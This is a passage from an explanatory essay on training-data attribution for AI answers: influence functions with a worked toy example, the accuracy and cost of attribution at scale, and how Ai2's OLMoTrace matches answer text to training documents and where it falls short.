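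Highlighting random words helped almost as much as showing examples, although it gave no guidance about which words mattered. People may have used much of what the examples could add, or they may have read more carefully because there was something extra on the screen. In the second case, the content of the examples could account for little of the 8 points. The intervals are too wide to tell which explanation is right.

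The dataset also didn't include the explanations participants saw. Guo and colleagues generated new ones by following the original instructions, so their estimate of the available information may not match what was on the screen.

In their framework, an ideal user who already has the full case gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from the case and the prediction and can't contain anything that the user couldn't work out from them. Unlike the ideal user, a real user doesn't already know how cases relate to right answers, so she can learn from a labelled neighbour. The birdwatcher, for example, might learn from photos 2 and 3 that Marsh Wrens can look very much like House Wrens.

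Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the answer, because an explanation can help by showing people when to rely on their own knowledge. For example, if the AI predicted two neighbours of the present case wrongly, the user has good reason to think again, even though those errors don't prove that the AI is wrong about this case.

### Similar examples and influential examples

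In all of these experiments, the researchers chose examples for their similarity rather than their measured influence on the prediction. For incomes, biographies and loans, they compared the data itself, such as age and education or the words in a biography, so they would have found the same neighbours whichever model had made the prediction. In the two photo experiments, they compared the model's internal representations, so the neighbours were photos that the model represented similarly. Neither method shows whether removing a neighbour from the training data would have changed the prediction.

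Poché and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand why a model treats two cases as similar. If both are red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model is using the shape. An influential example could be even harder to interpret, because it may not resemble the user's case.

Influential examples might also make the most effective warning less reliable. Koh and Liang explained that examples a model fits badly tend to have more influence, so a display of influential examples could contain many that the AI got wrong, even when its current answer was right. The display could still reveal mislabelled cases.

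None of these five studies compares training examples chosen by similarity with those chosen by influence. Chen and colleagues mention influence functions as a more sophisticated way to choose examples, but they used nearest neighbours for simplicity. A direct test would give people the same decisions and the same number of labelled training cases, chosen by similarity for one group, by influence for another and at random for a third. It would also need a fourth group that saw only the AI's answer.

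## Tracing an answer to its training data: methods, accuracy and a public tool

To show users the training examples that influenced an answer, a developer first has to find them. Leave-one-out retraining, which retrains the model without each document in turn, would identify them exactly. But the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains about 3.2 billion documents, according to the *OLMoTrace* paper. Even at one hour per retraining, the process would take about 365,000 years, and training a model of that size takes far longer than an hour.

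Developers can therefore either estimate the results of retraining, usually with influence functions, or search for training text that resembles the answer, as Ai2's public tool OLMoTrace does.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They estimate how far the model's parameters would move if one training example lost its weight, and how much that movement would change the loss on the test case:

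estimated influence of example *i* = (1 ÷ *n*) × gradient of the test loss × inverse Hessian × gradient of example *i*'s loss

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and each example has a weight of 1 ÷ *n* in the average training loss. The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. During training, each example pushes the parameters towards values that lower its own loss. These pushes balance at the end of training, and removing an example takes its push out of that balance.

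The Hessian describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how fast its gradient changes as the parameters move. Its inverse converts the removed example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move without that example. They would move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the test loss then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the user's case.

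The toy model that predicted the mean of 2, 4 and 9 has a single parameter, its prediction of 5, so every part of the formula is a single number. The gradient of a squared error is twice the gap between the prediction and the true value. For the test case, whose true value is 6, the gradient is 2 × (5 − 6) = −2. The Hessian is 2, so its inverse is ½. For the training value 9, the gradient is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the estimate is ⅓ × (−2) × ½ × (−8) = +2.67.

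| Training value | Gradient of its loss | Estimated influence | Exact change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −8 | +2.67 | +8 |
| 2 | +6 | −2 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.67 | −0.75 |

The estimate correctly identifies the 9 as the most influential value and correctly predicts that removing either the 2 or the 4 would improve the model. But it gives the 9 only a third of its real effect, and it makes the 2 look three times as harmful as the 4 when they did equal harm. It also predicts that removing the 2 would lower the loss by 2, which is impossible because the loss with all the data is 1 and a squared error can't be negative.

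These errors arise because the formula assumes the test loss keeps changing at the same rate. Removing the 2 moves the prediction past the true value of 6 to 6.5, so the loss falls to zero and then starts to rise again. The formula also underestimates how far the prediction moves. Removing the 9 lowers the prediction by 2, but the estimate is 1.33.

Both errors shrink as the dataset grows, because each example matters less. If the training set contained 1,000 copies of each value, the estimate for removing a single 9 would be within about 0.1% of the exact change. A display of influential examples may also need only a correct ranking. The size of each estimate matters more if a company wants to tell users how much of an answer came from one document, or to pay its author accordingly.

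### Why language models are harder

Language models have plenty of training examples, but the formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the average loss and that the loss curves upwards from there in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse may not exist.

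The usual fix alters the Hessian so that it can be inverted, but the resulting score then estimates something slightly different. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, therefore interprets influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

Storage is another obstacle. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, put the gradient of one training example at 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 62 gigabytes for one with 32 billion. For the larger model, gradients for 3.2 billion documents would fill about 200 billion gigabytes. Their method compresses each of these gradients to about 116 kilobytes, which would reduce the total to about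 370,000 gigabytes.

Computing and storing each compressed gradient took them a quarter of a second on one advanced chip. If Ai2's documents took no longer than the examples in that test, processing them all would take 25 years on one chip, or about nine days on a thousand. A large company could afford that, but checking the results against retraining at this scale would be too expensive for anyone. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues checked only whether their compressed scores matched those from EK-FAC, an established influence method that uses a simplified Hessian. They had tested both methods against retraining on the much smaller GPT-2.

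### How accurate current methods are

The best results come from small, tightly controlled tests. For *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), researchers briefly trained existing language models further on 512 short passages. They then repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 new passages. On GPT-2, the two best methods produced rankings of the 50 passages similar to those from the repeated training, with average correlations of 0.845 and 0.833, where 1 is a perfect match.

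This test favoured the methods because the further training had only 16 updates to the model, and each repetition kept everything else the same, so chance differences between training runs could not obscure the effect of one passage. Ai2's training data contains about 70 million times as much text as this further training used. One of the two methods, MAGIC, is also hard to scale to many questions, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, and chatbot users keep asking new ones.

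#### Finding documents that state a fact

An end user who asks where an answer came from probably expects to see documents that state it. Yu and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing invented functions and varied the number of documents per function. With one document per function, an influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared in its top 50 results. The accuracy of EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%.

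The methods may have measured influence correctly despite these low scores. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may hardly change the model, so each could have little leave-one-out influence, as the 2 and the 4 did in the toy model. A method can therefore measure influence correctly and still fail to show users the documents they expect.

Yu and colleagues did find a fixable fault in the standard loss, which shrinks the gradient of any word the model already predicts confidently. For a word with a probability of 99%, the gradient is a hundredth of its size under an alternative loss called negative log-odds. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore count for little, and averaging over the whole document reduces their weight further. Depending on the method, the share of right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when Yu and colleagues used negative log-odds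 and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document.

The new loss also helped in a test on real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. With the new loss, the largest drop for TRAK was 40%, up from 8%, which suggests that TRAK was finding documents the model depended on.

BM25, a much simpler method, did well on the invented functions from the start. It is a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. It succeeded because the functions had unique names that appeared in both the questions and the documents, but a real question may use quite different words from the document that answers it.

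#### Influential but unhelpful sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find the training text that taught a model something specific. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with certain sentences removed, such as every sentence that mentioned both Paris and France. If only the first model knew that Paris was the capital of France, it had presumably learned this from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten sentences a method ranked as most influential were among those removed.

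The methods did well on one grammatical pattern, the use of words such as "few" after "there are", where up to 86% of the top ten results came from the right set. For pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, while BM25 scored 100%. For facts, the highest figures were 35% for a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

For factual questions, the other sentences in the top ten were often related to the question but didn't answer it. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

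Such a fragment may have influenced the answer, since every mention of a city could make the model a little more likely to name it. But it would not help anyone judge whether the answer was right.

Many facts may have no set of documents that taught them directly. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text covered reasonably well. When the researchers removed the sentences containing both names in a fact and retrained the model, it lost only 261 of these facts. It may have guessed the others from related facts or learned them from mentions that the filter missed.

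These results all came from small models. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues that used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, and 500 documents is more than a user would read to check one answer.

#### Disagreement between methods

Different methods also select different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models, each trained separately for five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text comparisons by a separate model, and shared words.

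The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would score higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used a separate model's text comparisons.

A high score in this test does not always mean agreement, because the researchers fitted the direction of the relationship separately for each case. A method that ranked every pair in the opposite order to another would still have predicted that method's choices perfectly. The low scores between families therefore mean that one family's rankings were poor predictors of another's, even when reversed.

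The comparison shows that two honest companies using different methods could give a user quite different lists of "influential" documents for the same answer. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could pick whichever method supported the claim they wanted to make about a model's sources. The comparison can't show which method is right, because it did not include retraining.

The best method may depend on what the user wants to trace. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* compared methods by giving small models one more training step on the passages each method had picked, then measuring how much this changed the probability of the model's own sentence. With a single Wikipedia passage, BM25's choice changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the paper's own influence method and 4% for another called TrackStar. With 20 passages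 chosen to trace literary style, the paper's method changed it by 471% and BM25 by 104%, perhaps because BM25 matches words and an author's style can carry over without the same ones.

### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, finds training documents that share wording with a model's answer. According to GeekWire, users who get an answer from an Ai2 model on the institute's Playground website can press a "Show OLMoTrace" button to highlight the matching phrases and list the documents beside the answer.

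The tool first finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear in the training data. Each passage must stay within one sentence, begin and end with whole words, and not lie inside a longer match. The training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so scanning it for every answer would take too long. Ai2 has instead sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The tool can then look up a passage directly, and if the whole passage isn't there, it can tell from the neighbouring entries how much of it is.

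Many matches are ordinary phrases, so the tool keeps only the rarest. It scores each match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, which gives low scores to passages that are long or contain unusual words. It keeps the lowest-scoring passages, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length.

The tool then fetches up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping passages and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, it uses BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the user's question and the whole answer, and gives the more relevant ones brighter colours.

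In a test on 98 conversations from within Ai2, finding the passages and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The first document in the list averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. The team had also used GPT-4o as a judge while adjusting the tool, which may have raised these scores. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave averages of 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five, slightly higher than GPT-4o's scores for that version.

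Relevance here means being on the same topic. A document could score 3 and be wrong, or have had no effect on the model.

#### What a match means

The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as a citation or evidence for it. The tool does not test what the model would have written without the document. A document may also share a phrase with the answer but contradict the rest of it.

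This warning is hard to reconcile with some of the uses Ai2 has suggested. Its researchers told GeekWire that the sum 36 + 59 and its answer, 95, appear several times in their training data, so a model might be repeating the answer instead of working it out. The model may have copied the answer, but finding the sum in the data doesn't show that it did. A better test would be to ask for sums that never appear there. If the model got those right too, it could have worked out 36 + 59 without copying.

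Fact-checking is another suggested use. In the paper's example, an Ai2 model writes that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool finds the same words in the training data. The user can read the surrounding text and often follow a link to the original web page.

That helps if the page is reliable. But the tool's lead researcher, Jiacheng Liu, told GeekWire that some training documents contain false statements that mislead the model. If the model repeats one of these statements word for word, OLMoTrace will highlight it just as it would a true one. A user who treats the highlight as confirmation would then be more confident that the false statement is true.

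#### Altered text

Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few words. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They renamed some of the variables and functions in fragments of code, then searched 100,000 pieces of code for the original. A method that always listed the original first would score 100, and one that always listed it second would score 50.

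| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | The researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A very short fragment rarely contains a changed name, so OLMoTrace can match all of it. In a longer fragment, each changed name breaks the match and leaves short pieces that many other programs share. The rival method first looks for code that is similar overall, then compares many small pieces, which don't have to form one unbroken match.

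The researchers made the changes by inserting random names, so the results may differ for code that a model has adapted itself. They may also have scored their own method on a test in which they altered only half the fragments, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, the cause of the problem is clear and should affect ordinary prose too. OLMoTrace could miss a sentence that a chatbot has reworded from a training document, so an answer without highlights may still closely follow someone else's work.

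No published study appears to have examined how people use OLMoTrace. Ai2 tested its speed and the relevance of its results, but not how many people press the button, whether they read the documents or what they conclude from them. It would be particularly useful to know whether users take a bright highlight as a sign that a statement is true, as some people in an earlier experiment did with the mere presence of links.

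### Training documents and retrieved sources

A list of training documents beside an answer looks much like the sources in an AI search engine, but a search engine such as Perplexity finds its documents first and gives them to the model to use in writing the answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Training documents shaped the model's parameters beforehand, and OLMoTrace looks for matches among them only after the model has finished writing.

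To check a fact, a user needs a reliable document that supports the claim, whether or not the model learned from it. A retrieved source usually works better than a training document because it can be more recent and the user can see whether the model reported it correctly.

Neither training documents nor retrieved sources provide an independent check on an answer. If the model repeats a false statement from a training document, a user who reads that document will find the same mistake. A false statement in a retrieved source can likewise mislead both the model and the user. A separate search after the answer would be safer. The OLMoTrace paper mentions a feature of Google's Gemini app that does this, highlighting parts of an answer and showing similar results from Google Search.

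Training documents are more useful for judging whether an answer is reliable. If an answer about medication closely matched an old forum post, that would be a reason to doubt it. But OLMoTrace can't establish that the model relied on the post, and influence methods often rank less informative text above the documents that state a fact. Finding no match is also weak evidence that the answer didn't come from the training data, because the model may have reworded what it learned. For most users, the system's record on similar questions would be more informative and easier to understand.

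The human resources worker whose colleagues asked a chatbot the wrong questions needed a way to help them ask better ones. A retrieved document can introduce the terms specialists use, which might help someone ask a more precise question, and a training document on the same subject could do the same. Some of Ai2's training data pairs requests with good answers, and these requests could in principle show people how to phrase their own.

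A user checking for plagiarism needs the training data, because a retrieved source can't reveal text that the model memorised. OLMoTrace suits this purpose better than influence methods, which may return training examples that look nothing like the answer. Wührl and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people without expertise could use those examples.

OLMoTrace works with any model whose provider has the full training data, so companies that don't disclose their data could run the tool themselves and show users only the matching excerpts. But its developers acknowledge that it can expose copyrighted text, personal information and offensive material. A company facing lawsuits over its training data would therefore have a reason not to offer it.
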